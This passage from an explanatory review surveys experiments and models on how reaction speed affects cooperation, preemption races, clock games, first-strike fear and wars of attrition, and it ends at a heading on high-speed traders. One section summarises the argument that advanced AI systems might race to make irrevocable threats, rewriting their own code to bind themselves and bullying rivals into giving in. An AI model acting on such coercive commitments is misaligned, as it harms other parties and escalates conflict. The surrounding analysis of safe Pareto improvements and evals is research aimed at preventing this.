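| 60 seconds | 66% (84%) | 67% (85%) |
| 20 seconds | 63% (79%) | 52% (47%) |

A random ending made no clear difference to cooperation in the longer games and reduced it in the shorter ones. Players who knew when the game would end tended to defect shortly before it, but they did so later as they gained experience. In the 60-second games, cooperation broke down about 18 seconds before the end in the first six games and about 7 seconds before it in the last five. In the 20-second games, the gap shrank from 7.4 to 3.8 seconds. Under backward induction, players would learn to defect earlier, as people do in games with separate rounds. The players' reactions also became faster with practice, but this did not account for the change.

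Bigoni and colleagues attribute the low cooperation in short random games to what players learn from their earnings. Many of these games end within a few seconds, before defecting has lowered the defector's earnings. Let *q* be what a constant defector earns per second against a conditional cooperator, who loses the same amount. If a share *p* of opponents are conditional cooperators and the rest always defect, conditional cooperation earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*q* per second and constant defection earns *pq*. Conditional cooperation therefore earns more whenever *p* is greater than *q*.

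Players who started out cooperating took around 1.5 seconds to give up on a defector. From these delays, Bigoni and colleagues calculated *q*, the share of opponents a player must expect to cooperate before cooperation is worth trying. It was 0.06 in games that always lasted 60 seconds and 0.14 in games that always lasted 20. When games had the same average lengths but ended at random, it was 0.21 and 0.48. The average length of a contest can therefore understate the importance of the reaction lag, because the lag takes up most of the shortest contests.

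The researchers also ran games with the same varied lengths as the short random ones, but announced each length in advance. The share of players who began by cooperating rose from 66% to 78%, and average cooperation rose from 52% to 57%. Both the very short games and the uncertainty about length seem to have reduced cooperation.

The behavior of two English Channel ferry companies fits the finding that competitors can keep cooperating even when they know the end is coming. The companies raised their prices substantially when the Channel Tunnel was about to take most of their market. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that their results may explain why the approaching end did not set off a price war, although the companies may also have had less to fear from regulators by then.

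In both experiments, each player saw exactly what the other was doing. Bigoni and colleagues warn that cooperation may be hard or impossible to sustain if players act often but get only imperfect information about each other's actions. Reacting quickly does little to help an agent that cannot tell whether its rival has defected.

### Why groups find it harder

In a two-player game, the players don't need to agree on who should respond to a defection. In *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-goods Experiment*, Oprea, Charness and Friedman (2014) studied groups of four students, each with 25 tokens. Each token a player kept earned that player 1 point, while each token put in a shared account earned all four players 0.3 points each. If everyone contributed all their tokens, each player earned 30 points, compared with 25 if everyone kept them. But a player could earn still more by keeping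 their own tokens while the others contributed. Depending on the treatment, players could either change their contributions at any time over ten minutes or make one choice in each of ten one-minute rounds.

Continuous time increased cooperation far less than it had with two players. Oprea and colleagues found that average contributions rose from 4.2 tokens when play was in rounds to 7.4 in continuous time, and the median rose from 0.7 to 3.9. With only about five groups in each version, they could not clearly distinguish the increase from chance. Contributions also declined over the ten minutes in both versions.

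The payoffs show why a quick answer is less effective in a group. Suppose all four contribute everything and then one stops:

| Who has stopped contributing | Defector's earnings | Earnings of each remaining contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | no defector | 30 |
| The defector | 47.5 | 22.5 |
| The defector and one other | 40 | 15 |
| The defector and two others | 32.5 | 7.5 |
| Everyone | 25 | no contributors left |

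When another player responds by withdrawing their own tokens, the defector loses 7.5 points, but so does each player who is still contributing, because players cannot withhold the shared benefit from the defector alone. The defector remains better off than under full cooperation until all three others have withdrawn, so one quick reaction is not enough to make defection unprofitable. If each player waits to see whether someone else will respond, the group's reaction time can be much longer than any member's.

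The other three also cannot simply ignore the defector. Oprea and colleagues note that three contributors together get back only 0.9 points for every token they put in, so they would do better to keep their tokens.

Quick signals are also harder to read in a group. Between two players, a brief switch to cooperation is clearly an invitation, but in a group the others may think it is meant for someone else, or wait for someone else to accept it. A player who stops cooperating to punish a defector also looks just like a second defector. Oprea and colleagues point out that continuous time also failed to produce cooperation in a hawk-dove game with twelve players.

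Free written chat largely solved the problem, raising the median contribution to 10.8 tokens with rounds and to all 25 in continuous time. It also made behaviour steadier. In continuous time, the median player's changes in contribution over the ten minutes totalled 609 tokens without chat and 105 with it. Groups in which all four players agreed on a plan almost never broke it in continuous time, while agreements among three usually collapsed. In the games with rounds, groups broke two of the three four-person agreements that they made before the late stages. Fast reactions helped these groups enforce an agreement once they had a way to make one. A small menu of preset messages, such as asking a named player to move left or right, had no significant effect.

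### Coordination without a temptation to defect

In some games, the difficulty is getting everyone to make matching choices, though nobody would gain by switching alone afterwards. In a minimum-effort game, everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group, so any effort above that level is wasted. *A minimum effort coordination game experiment in continuous time* (Leng, Friesen and colleagues, 2017) found no significant difference in cooperation between continuous time and separate rounds. Showing players the effort of every group member raised average effort, but only in continuous time. The lowest effort was also substantially higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. With less information, players rarely raised their efforts together.

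Deck and Nikiforakis (2012), in *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, found a stronger effect of visibility. When players could see everyone's choices in real time, almost all groups reached the best outcome. Real-time information brought no improvement when players sat in a virtual circle and saw only their immediate neighbours' choices. These players could respond instantly to a neighbour and still not know that someone across the circle was limiting everyone's payoff by choosing a low effort.

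Pairs find coordination easier. In a stag hunt, both players do best if they both choose an ambitious option, but a player who chooses it alone gets nothing. A safer option always pays something. *Essays on Bimatrix Games in the Laboratory* (Zhao, 2021) tested several versions with students. In the simplest, depending on the payoffs, students spent 43 to 63% of their time at the best outcome when they played ten six-second rounds, and 67 to 81% when they played in continuous time. In continuous time, a player could try the ambitious option briefly and retreat if the partner did not follow.

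In a battle of the sexes, both players want to make matching choices but prefer different matches. In 60-second games with two simple options, Zhao found that playing in continuous time rather than in rounds raised the share of time that pairs matched from 53–60% to 71–82%. In two-minute games the advantage disappeared. Pairs matched 63–68% of the time in continuous time and 69–71% with rounds, a difference that could be due to chance. Pairs in continuous time still found their first match sooner. But in the second half of the game, only 24% took turns fairly at getting their preferred outcome, compared with 53% of pairs playing in rounds. Another 23% mostly stayed at the match that favoured one player, compared with 6% with rounds.

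Rounds make it obvious how long a turn should last. In continuous time, players have to work out when to switch as well as who goes first, and every badly timed switch costs both of them money. In *Taking Turns in Continuous Time*, Zhao (2021) added a regular signal to a continuous-time game without changing the payoffs. The signal greatly improved coordination and turn-taking without slowing anyone's reactions.

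## When the first move ends the game: single prizes and first strikes

In the real-time prisoner's dilemma, a player whose opponent defected could respond within a second, with most of the game still left. A response is worth much less when the first move has already decided the outcome. For example, an army whose missiles have been destroyed cannot use them to retaliate. In other contests, the loser could respond at once but would do better to wait.

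### Racing until leading pays no more than following

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies two firms that can each adopt a new technology once. The cost of adopting falls over time, so each firm has a reason to wait, but the first to adopt earns more until the other follows.

Suppose two firms share a market that will last ten years, and adopting with *x* years left costs *x*². The numbers are invented, and interest is ignored. Each firm earns 5 a year if neither has adopted and 8 if both have. If only one has adopted, it earns 12 and the other earns 4.

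A firm that has fallen behind gains 4 a year by adopting. If it adopts with *x* years left, its total gain is 4*x* − *x*², which is largest when *x* is 2, so it follows after year 8 however early the leader moved. If the leader adopts with *x* years left, the leader's total profit over the ten years is 42 + 7*x* − *x*², and the follower's is 54 − *x*.

| Leader adopts after | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
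|---|---|---|
| 6.5 years | 54.25 | 50.5 |
| 6 years | 54 | 50 |
| 5 years | 52 | 49 |
| 4 years | 48 | 48 |
| 3 years | 42 | 47 |

A firm that knew it would be first to adopt would do so after 6.5 years. But as in the earlier example of a product launch, each firm tries to move before the other, which brings the first adoption forward to year four, when the leader and the follower earn the same. Economists call this rent equalization. Each firm earns 48, less than the 50 it would have earned if the technology had never existed. If both had waited and adopted together after 8.5 years, each would have earned 52.25.

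Fast reactions do not stop this race. A firm that learns of its rival's adoption within a microsecond still waits four years to follow, because adopting at once would cost 36 and bring in only 24. How long the leader has the market to itself depends on how fast the technology gets cheaper, not on reaction times.

In *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, Steg (2016) checked whether the result depends on how the model treats time. He allowed firms to adopt only on certain dates, then moved the dates closer together. In the limit, one firm adopts as soon as leading pays as much as following, and each firm is equally likely to be the one that adopts.

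Late joint adoption can survive exactly when adopting together at the best date pays each firm at least as much as it could earn by leading at any earlier date. The example fails this test because joint adoption pays 52.25, while leading can pay 54.25. But if a lone adopter earned 9.5 a year instead of 12, it could get at most about 52.06 by leading, so it would do better to wait. The break-even point is 10 a year.

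Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, notes that joint adoption is likely to be possible when the follower would respond soon. In the example, a leader that picked its best date would be alone for 18 months if it earned 12 a year, but only three months if it earned 9.5.

Reaction speed matters in this milder case, as it did in the market-entry game. Steg shows that if firms can move only on separate dates, however close together, the race is the only symmetric subgame perfect equilibrium, though joint adoption can still be an epsilon-equilibrium. When the leader's advantage is large, there is no joint-adoption equilibrium, so a shorter lag cannot restore it.

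### Doubts, crowds and collisions

A firm's doubt about its rival can slow the race even when the advantage of adopting first is large. Hendricks supposes that each firm thinks there is a small chance, *q*, that the other is an imitator, which can copy a technology but never adopts first. If one firm lets year 4 pass without adopting, the other starts to suspect it of being an imitator and feels less need to hurry. Each firm can therefore gain by posing as an imitator, so both hold back for a while, and then each adopts at a random moment before the leader's ideal date.

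If the payoff from leading grows at a steady rate *a* and the payoff from following grows at a lower steady rate *b*, the quiet period lasts for a share *q*^((*a* − *b*)/*a*) of the time between year 4 and the ideal date, where *q* is the level of doubt. In the example, *a* is roughly 2.5 a year and *b* is 1, so a 10% doubt keeps both firms quiet for about a quarter of that time. If *b* were 2, the share would be over 60%. Two programs that could read each other's code would not have this doubt, so they would race from the start.

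Adding competitors can make firms invest at the same time. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) shows that when firms compete hard to avoid being last, none may want to invest first. Suppose three firms earn nothing until they invest, and investing with *x* years left costs *x*². A firm earns 8 a year while it is the only investor, 6 while there are two and 2 once there are three. The last firm invests with one year left and makes a total profit of 1. Competition to avoid being last makes the second investment happen earlier, until it also yields a profit of only 1, which happens with five years left. Investing slightly earlier than that would add about 10 in costs per extra year but only 8 in income, so two firms invest at the same moment, which an observer might mistake for one copying the other.

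Competitors can also do worse by accidentally moving at the same time. If both firms in the two-firm example adopted after four years, each would earn 32 instead of 48. Models of preemption usually assume that the firms can settle who goes first. Thijssen (2012), in *Equilibria in Continuous Time Preemption Games with Spectrally-Negative Markovian Payoffs*, argues that if conditions change too fast for the players to settle this, neither will risk moving at the same time as the other, and the pressure to preempt may be weaker. This is a reason to doubt that a faster environment always means more racing, but it applies only if moving at the same time is worse than coming second.

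### An investment that only one person can make

In the technology race, the loser can still adopt later. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, tested a harsher case with 72 students in Santa Cruz, in which only the first to invest earned anything. The value of an investment started at 50 and rose or fell by 3% five times a second, with a slight upward drift. The opportunity could also vanish at any moment. Each student had a private cost, drawn at random between 50 and 80, and the first to invest earned the value minus their own cost.

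The students played ten rounds alone, 25 in groups of three and then ten more alone. In the groups, they learned only after each round when the others had tried to invest. Seeing this sooner would not have helped, because nothing was left to take once a rival had moved.

Someone investing alone should wait for a large profit, because the value may keep rising and the only risk of waiting is that the opportunity vanishes. The best plan is to wait until the value reaches about 1.5 times the cost in one of Anderson and colleagues' two settings, and about 1.8 times in the other. A student with a cost of 60 should therefore wait for a value of about 90 or 108, depending on the setting.

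With rivals, the calculation is much like bidding in a sealed auction. Holding out for more raises the profit from winning but lowers the chance of winning. In equilibrium, the student with the lowest cost invests first, so each student can plan as if all the rivals have higher costs. If the opportunity never vanished, the best plan would be to wait until the value equals the expected cost of the cheapest of those rivals. For a student with cost *C* and *n* rivals, that is:

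(*nC* + 80)/(*n* + 1)

With a cost of 60, this gives 70 against one rival, about 67 against two and 62 against nine. The risk that the opportunity vanishes lowers these figures slightly. The first few rivals reduce the target profit the most, since two are enough to cut it from 30 or 48 points to less than 7.

| Setting | Median value at investment, alone | Median value at investment, two rivals |
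|---|---|---|
| Best to wait for about 1.5 times the cost | about 80 | 66–67 |
| Best to wait for about 1.8 times the cost | about 87 | 66–67 |

These medians correct for rounds that ended before a student had invested. Competition lowered the value at which students invested by about 14 points in one setting and 20 in the other. The fall was smaller than theory predicted because students playing alone mostly invested too early. With rivals, students' choices were close to the equilibrium. As the theory predicted, the difference between the two settings disappeared under competition, where the threat from rivals outweighs everything else. The experiment did not test the predictions for numbers of rivals other than zero and two. The version published in 2010 reports the same drastic effect of competition.

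The student with the lowest cost won about 80% of the time, so the investment usually went to the person who could profit most from it. But the students followed a simpler rule than the theory's, aiming for about the same profit whatever their cost, when those with higher costs should have accepted less. This mattered little, because the best rule of this kind earned only a fraction of a cent less per round than the equilibrium strategy.

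The students raced harder as they gained experience. Those in the first setting began by aiming for about 7 points of profit and lowered their target by about 0.11 points a round. Those in the other setting began at about 8 and lowered theirs by about 0.21. Over 25 rounds, these trends bring the targets down to about 4 and 3. The best fixed target against the students' actual choices over the whole experiment was 7.5.

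The decline seems to come largely from students being beaten to an investment. After a loss, they cut their next target by about 40% of the profit they had missed. Students who won with a lower target than they needed did not clearly raise it. These reactions explain only a small part of the variation between rounds, but their effect is the opposite of that seen in the real-time prisoner's dilemma, where practice led people to cooperate for longer.

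In the setting that most rewarded patience, students kept some of their haste after the competition ended. When investing alone, they invested at an average value of about 96 before the competitive rounds and 79 afterwards. In the other setting, the average hardly changed.

### What changes when people can see the first move

*Clock Games* (Brunnermeier and Morgan, 2006) directly compared hidden and visible moves. Six people each held an asset whose price rose by 2% every half-second period. The asset's true value rose with the price at first, but in each period there was a 1% chance that it would stop rising for good. Each person then received a message, at a random time within the next 90 periods, that the asset was overpriced. The first three people to sell got the current price. The third sale ended the round, and the other three got only the true value.

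Each person wanted to hold on while the price rose, but not to be the fourth to sell. The messages came at different times, so a person who had just received one could not tell whether the others had known for 40 seconds or would not hear for another 40.

In some sessions nobody could see the others sell, and in others the screen announced every sale. The theory predicts that when people see the first sale, everyone else sells immediately, because that sale shows that somebody believes the price is too high and leaves only two places for the other five people.

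| Average number of periods | Sales hidden | Sales visible |
|---|---|---|
| From own message to sale, first seller | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| From first to second sale | 23.5 | 4.2 |
| From second to third sale | 15.5 | 1.9 |

When people could see each other's sales, the second seller followed the first after about two seconds instead of twelve. The first seller waited about as long either way, and the small difference could be due to chance. A fast reaction could win one of the two remaining places, but it could not take anything back from the first seller.

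Such a rush can start by mistake. Brunnermeier and Morgan calculate that if everyone follows the first sale and each person has a 2.4% chance of selling too soon, about 14% of rounds would end before the asset is overpriced. That matches the share they observed when sales were visible. However, about as many rounds ended too early when sales were hidden, which a small rate of independent errors cannot explain. Some people seem to have become nervous as the price climbed and sold without waiting for a message.

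The third seller also waited less when people learned the news closer together. The average wait after the message was 6.7 periods when all the messages arrived within 50 periods, and 12.3 when they arrived within 90. If everyone learns at nearly the same time, each person has less reason to hope that the others don't know yet. Software agents that watch the same data feed might be in this position, although all the players here were people.

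Other experiments suggest that a running clock makes people hurry. *Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments* repeated the game and found that people sold sooner when it unfolded in real time than when they had to choose a selling time in advance. A clock had a similar effect in the centipede game, where two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. In exact equilibrium the first player takes it immediately, but Hendricks cites an experiment in which only 37 of 662 games ended that way. When Cox and James, in *Clocks and Trees*, had people play against a clock instead of in turns, cooperation broke down as the theory predicts, so playing in real time is not enough to make people patient.

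### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In a military crisis, striking first may be worse than peace but better than being struck. A small model shows how far the mutual fear Schelling described can spread.

Suppose a country loses nothing if peace holds and 100 if it is struck first. If it strikes first, it loses *a*, which includes the damage from any retaliation the victim can still manage. If both countries decide to strike, each is equally likely to land the first blow. A government that puts the probability of attack at *q* expects to lose 100*q* by waiting and *a* + *q*(100 − *a*)/2 by striking. Striking is better if *q* is above 2*a*/(100 + *a*). If a first strike would destroy most of the rival's weapons, so that *a* is only 20, striking is better when the chance of attack is above one in three. If *a* is 90, the chance has to be above about 95%.

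Governments do not know each other's exact costs. Suppose that 10% of governments would attack in any case, through error or ambition, and that the rest would attack only out of fear. Let *a* vary evenly among them between 0 and 50. The reasoning then goes as follows:

- With a 10% chance of attack, governments for which *a* is below about 5 prefer to strike. Including them, the chance of attack is 19%.
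- At 19%, governments with somewhat higher costs also prefer to strike, which raises the chance to 29%.
- Further steps raise it to 41%, 56%, 81% and finally 100%.

Almost all these governments would have kept the peace if they had been sure the other side would too. Each step takes place only in their calculations, so no shots or threats are needed.

The process can also stop early. If *a* varies evenly between 0 and 100, the chance of attack rises from 10% to 20% and stays there. If it varies between 80 and 100, the chance stays at 10%. The outcome depends on how much a first strike reduces the victim's ability to hit back.

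A common worry is that automated weapons shorten the warning before an attack and so increase the pressure to strike first. Whether they do depends on how long a weapon takes to arrive compared with how long the defender needs to detect it, decide and fire back. If a missile takes ten minutes and the response takes fifteen, the defender loses its weapons before it can launch them. Making both ten times faster changes nothing, since one minute is still less than a minute and a half. But if weapons get faster while people still make the decision to respond, a defender that used to have enough time may no longer have it. Striking first then becomes less dangerous for the attacker, and each side has more reason to attack out of fear that the other will.

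Automating the response as well could restore the balance, because an attacker would again expect retaliation and have less reason to strike first. But a defender that must fire before the first missile lands has to act on a warning that may be false, which can make an accidental war more likely. In the model where *a* varies between 0 and 100, fear exactly doubles the underlying risk. If false alarms raised the chance of an attack that happens regardless of fear from 10% to 15%, the total chance of attack would rise from 20% to 30%.

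The classic reply is that a country does not need to respond quickly if its weapons can survive an attack. Missile submarines hidden at sea, the usual example, can retaliate hours or days later, so a first strike gains the attacker little however fast it comes, and *a* stays close to 100. The defender can also wait to find out whether a warning was real. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, slow retaliation is enough here because its damage would outweigh anything the attacker gained in the meantime.

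This protection depends on both sides believing that the weapons would survive and that somebody would give the order to use them. It offers less reassurance when neither side has such a reserve, as with two drone forces that each rely on a few bases and communication links. It could also weaken even if weapons got no faster. If better sensors made submarines easy to find, a first strike could again disarm the victim, and each side would have a reason to fear one.

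## Waiting for the other side to yield, and racing to commit

In a war of attrition, the side that moves first is the one that gives up, whereas a first strike rewards moving sooner. Two delivery companies might both lose money in a town that can support only one, each hoping the other will leave. AI developers can be in a similar position if each will stop only after another does. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, used the model to explain animal "displays", contests in which the animals make no physical contact and the one that continues longer wins.

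### How long to hold out

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each side, and each side loses 1 for every second it waits. If one side always quit after 30 seconds, the other would outlast it, and the first would do better to quit at once. Two evenly matched sides that behave alike must therefore quit at unpredictable moments.

To find how often, call the prize *V* and the waiting cost *c* per second, and suppose the rival quits at a rate of *r* per second. Waiting a very short time *h* costs *ch* and wins the prize with probability *rh*, which is worth *rhV* on average. If *rV* were above *c*, waiting would always beat quitting. If it were below *c*, quitting immediately would be better. A side is willing to quit at a random moment only if the two are equal, so:

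*r* = *c*/*V*

In the example, each side quits at a rate of 1% per second, so the contest ends at a rate of 2% per second and lasts 50 seconds on average. Each side spends an average of 50 on waiting, so together they spend an average of 100, the full value of the prize. Each side wins half the time, so its expected winnings are also 50 and its expected net gain is zero.

About one contest in seven lasts longer than 100 seconds, so even the winner pays more than the prize is worth. Continuing past that point is still reasonable for either side, because it can't recover what it has already paid, and the next second still costs 1 and brings a 1% chance of winning 100.

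*The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) solves the game for a much wider range of payoffs. Each side's quitting rate depends on its opponent's cost and prize, because it has to keep the opponent indifferent between waiting and quitting. If the prize is worth 200 to A and 100 to B, B quits at 0.5% per second and A at 1%, so A wins only a third of the time even though it values the prize more.

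The formula contains no reaction lag. A winner that takes a second to notice its victory loses about 1 point more than necessary. A faster winner avoids that loss, but neither has much reason to change how long it holds out. Hendricks and colleagues note that, without a deadline, the random-quitting equilibria are essentially the same in continuous time as in separate steps. Unlike the market-entry game, this one doesn't change suddenly at zero lag. Running the whole contest faster doesn't reduce the total loss either. If both sides lose points ten times as fast, the contest lasts five seconds on average, and they still lose 100 points between them.

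### Who gives way

The sides can also avoid the fight. If B is sure to hold out, A does best to quit at once, and if A is sure to quit at once, B loses nothing by planning to hold out. B then gets the whole prize and neither side spends anything. The roles can also be reversed, and there is a range of equilibria in between. For example, A might quit immediately 40% of the time, with both sides otherwise quitting at the usual rate. B then expects to gain 40, A expects to gain nothing, and together they spend 60 on average.

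Random quitting is also fragile. Hendricks and colleagues find that when the contest has a deadline, random quitting usually requires both sides to have the same payoffs. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon show in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information* (2019) that it disappears when payoffs fluctuate during the contest and the sides would get different amounts by quitting, at least if their strategies depend only on current conditions.

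The theory doesn't determine who yields, and which side does may have nothing to do with strength or need. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) study contests in which neither side knows how much the other wants the prize. They find that a visible difference between the sides can support very unequal behaviour even if it has no effect on payoffs. For example, two programs could in principle follow the rule that the one with the lower serial number gives way.

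Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested who yields when people can change their minds at any moment. Their students chose between an aggressive option, "hawk", and a yielding one, "dove", and earned points at these rates:

| Own choice | All opponents play hawk | All opponents play dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0 | 15 |
| Dove | 3 | 9 |

An agent gets a higher payoff from playing hawk when fewer than two thirds of its opponents play hawk, and from playing dove when more than two thirds do. At exactly two thirds, both strategies give a payoff of 5.

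Eight sessions, nearly all with 12 students, each had 20 two-minute periods. In half the periods, each student played against everyone else at once. In the other half, the software split the students into two fixed groups, and each student played only against the other group. The students did not know which version they were playing.

When everyone played everyone, the share of hawks reached about two thirds within seconds and stayed there. Total earnings were about 55% of the maximum, close to the prediction. With two groups, one group became more hawkish and the other gave way more often. By the end of a period, the shares of hawks in the two groups differed by about 60 percentage points, and earnings had risen to 77% of the maximum. The gains were very unequal. In the equilibrium the groups were moving towards, every hawk earns 15 and every dove earns 3.

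Which group gave way depended partly on luck and partly on what had happened in the previous period. The software chose everyone's starting option at random, and sometimes more than two thirds of one group started as hawks while a smaller share of the other did. If the group with more hawks had also been the hawkish one in the previous period, the other group gave way again about 90% of the time. If it had been the dovish one, the two groups were about equally likely to give way.

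Playing in real time did not prevent fights. The share of hawks jumped at the start of each period, and in the two-group version it began to fall only after 10 or 15 seconds. Oprea and colleagues suggest that students were pursuing short "vendettas", though they did not test this directly. *Beyond Hawks and Doves*, by Blázquez de Paz, Bigoni and Le Coq, reports a later two-group experiment in which one group was stronger than the other. They argue that such inequality can make coordination easier, partly because the weaker group then loses less when coordination fails.

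### From waiting to racing

The students could always switch back, so none of them could make a credible threat. Software may be able to. Suppose each side in the waiting contest can publish code that it cannot later change, much as a pricing program can commit a seller to a pricing rule. If A commits never to quit, B can only lose by waiting, so B should quit at once. A then gets 100 instead of an expected gain of zero. B could do the same to A, so each side wants to commit first.

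Faster reactions leave this prize the same size, because B just gives in sooner, but they can make collisions rarer. Suppose each side will be ready to commit at a random moment in the next 100 seconds, and each sees the other's commitment after one second. There is about a 2% chance that both commit before seeing the other's commitment, and then both keep paying. If the lag is a hundredth of a second, the chance is about 0.02%.

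But the race also gives both sides a reason to hurry. If they cut their preparation from 100 seconds to 10, a one-second lag causes a collision 19% of the time. If both are ready within the same second, they always collide. Faster communication therefore helps only if the agents do not speed up their commitments as much.

### Committing before thinking

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that advanced AI systems might fall into such races. The argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how the present situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats, even ones made purely to exploit them, unless doing so would damage their reputation too much. Whoever commits first can therefore largely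 control what the others do. In Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

Whether an agent commits "first" here depends on what it has learned about the others by then, not on clock time. An agent that discovers a rival's commitment early has to take it into account, while one that has not yet looked can still commit freely. Learning about a rival faster can therefore be a weakness, though it is an advantage in the prisoner's dilemma.

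Agents would all be better off if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing while it still knows little. So they might make commitments they would have rejected after more thought. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

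The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are two standard rules for a fair division, and they can differ a lot. Suppose two agents divide 100 hours of computing time, and one of them can use only 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives the limited agent 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have got, so the limited agent receives about 33. If the agents follow different rules, each could sincerely regard the other as the bully.

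One objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself just by changing its own code, that others might find its commitments easier to believe, and that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people. Another objection is that an agent foolish enough to commit in a hurry would be too foolish to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not rely on it.

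The post has no formal model or data, and Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big. The argument works only if agents can make commitments that others can see and believe, and if those others then give in.

### Refusing to give in

An agent could make it a policy never to give in to such commitments. Suppose the waiting contest stops after 300 seconds if nobody has quit. A side that commits to stay gains 100 if its rival gives in at once and loses 300 if the rival holds out. Committing has a positive average return only if the rival gives in more than 75% of the time, so it would become a losing choice if a little over a quarter of agents refused to give in.

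A policy of refusal can deter the other side only if that side knows about it before committing. If A has already committed, expecting B to give in, B loses 300 by refusing and nothing by giving in. B will then refuse only if it has also bound itself, and both will lose 300. A policy of refusal is therefore another commitment that an agent has to make early.

A milder policy is to reject unfair demands only some of the time. If a fair share is 50 and a rival demands 60, accepting 80% of the time leaves the rival with 48 on average, less than it would get by asking for the fair share. Fewer deals fail than if unfair demands were always refused, but the agents can still disagree about what is fair. In the computing example, the second agent asks for 50 hours because it follows the Nash rule. The first thinks 33 is fair, so it has to refuse at least a third of the time to keep the second from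 gaining by asking for more.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent could protect itself by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The revised post claims only that the method can stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

### Programs that read each other

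Commitments can also support cooperation if they depend on what the other side commits to. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other players' code before choosing an action. An equilibrium of this game is called a program equilibrium, an idea that Moshe Tennenholtz developed in 2004.

The two sellers earn 5 each if they keep prices high for a day and 2 each if both undercut. Both could submit the program "keep the price high if the other program is identical to this one, and undercut otherwise". A seller who submits anything else faces a rival who undercuts and earns at most 2, so neither gains by switching programs. This works even in a game with only one round, because the response to a defection comes before anybody has acted. The effect is the same as a reaction lag of zero.

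If agents cooperate only when their code is identical, a stray space could start a price war. A deeper problem is that there are too many equilibria. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that results of this kind allow almost any division of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can see that mutual cooperation beats what would otherwise happen. But in Chicken, each may expect the other to swerve, in which case no agreement looks better to both. Each also has a reason to claim it expects this even if it doesn't.

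The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency, such as readable code, can also make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive.

### Making a clash less costly

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for agreements that do not require the players to settle who should win. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. It is "safe" if this holds no matter how the players would otherwise have played.

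In one example of a safe Pareto improvement, two countries both want a desert with oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to send its army to demand the land, and if both demand it, they fight a war. To avoid this, the countries agree to send only their leaders instead, but they reward their commissions as if war would still break out when both demanded the land.

| The commissions' choices | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs with leaders only |
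|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −5 each | 1 each |
| One demands | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Neither demands | 1 each | 1 each |

The commissions face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war 10% of the time, each country gains 0.6 on average, but nobody needs to know that figure in advance. Each country's instruction has to depend on the other's, because if only one country gave up its army, it would be easy to invade. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such arrangements can be program equilibria if the default gives each side at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

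The guarantee compares the agreement only with the default. It does not rule out that a country could do better by publicly committing its army first, which would still leave the other country to choose between yielding and war. A country that expects a clash to be harmless might also appoint a more aggressive commission, which would give the other side a reason to reject the agreement.

Such agreements are not always available either. The desert example works because the countries have options they would normally never choose, and ordinary Chicken has none. Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by bringing in an outsider. In their version, both players get −9 if neither swerves, and their payoffs total 6 in every other outcome. The players write their choices on paper instead of driving. If both write "dare", they avoid the crash but pay the 24 points they have saved to the outsider,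 so each still ends up with −9 and has the same reason as before to swerve. The outsider buys the right to this payment beforehand, and the players keep that money whatever happens. In the equilibrium where each dares one time in six, the right is worth two thirds of a point.

This requires payments that both players value and a buyer who cannot influence the game. Several safe improvements may also exist at once, which gives the players something new to bargain over. In simulations with random games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made improvements much more common but tended to make choosing between them harder.

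*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) uses a form of renegotiation instead. Each side's program keeps its original demands, but if these would lead to a clash and both programs can renegotiate, they switch to an outcome that is better for both sides. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify only afterwards, which would be useful when agents cannot inspect each other's code in time.

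All these schemes have to be in place before the agents lock in incompatible demands, because an agent that has irrevocably committed to fighting, with no exception for a better deal, can no longer join a scheme. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) therefore describes how to test whether current AI models act or reason in ways that would rule out safe Pareto improvements.

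## High-speed traders on stock exchanges

Trading programs on stock exchanges interact thousands of times a day and react in microseconds, or millionths of a second. Yet the firms that own them have spent heavily for years to be slightly faster than each other. This suggests that quick reactions alone are not enough to produce restraint.

### How a race starts

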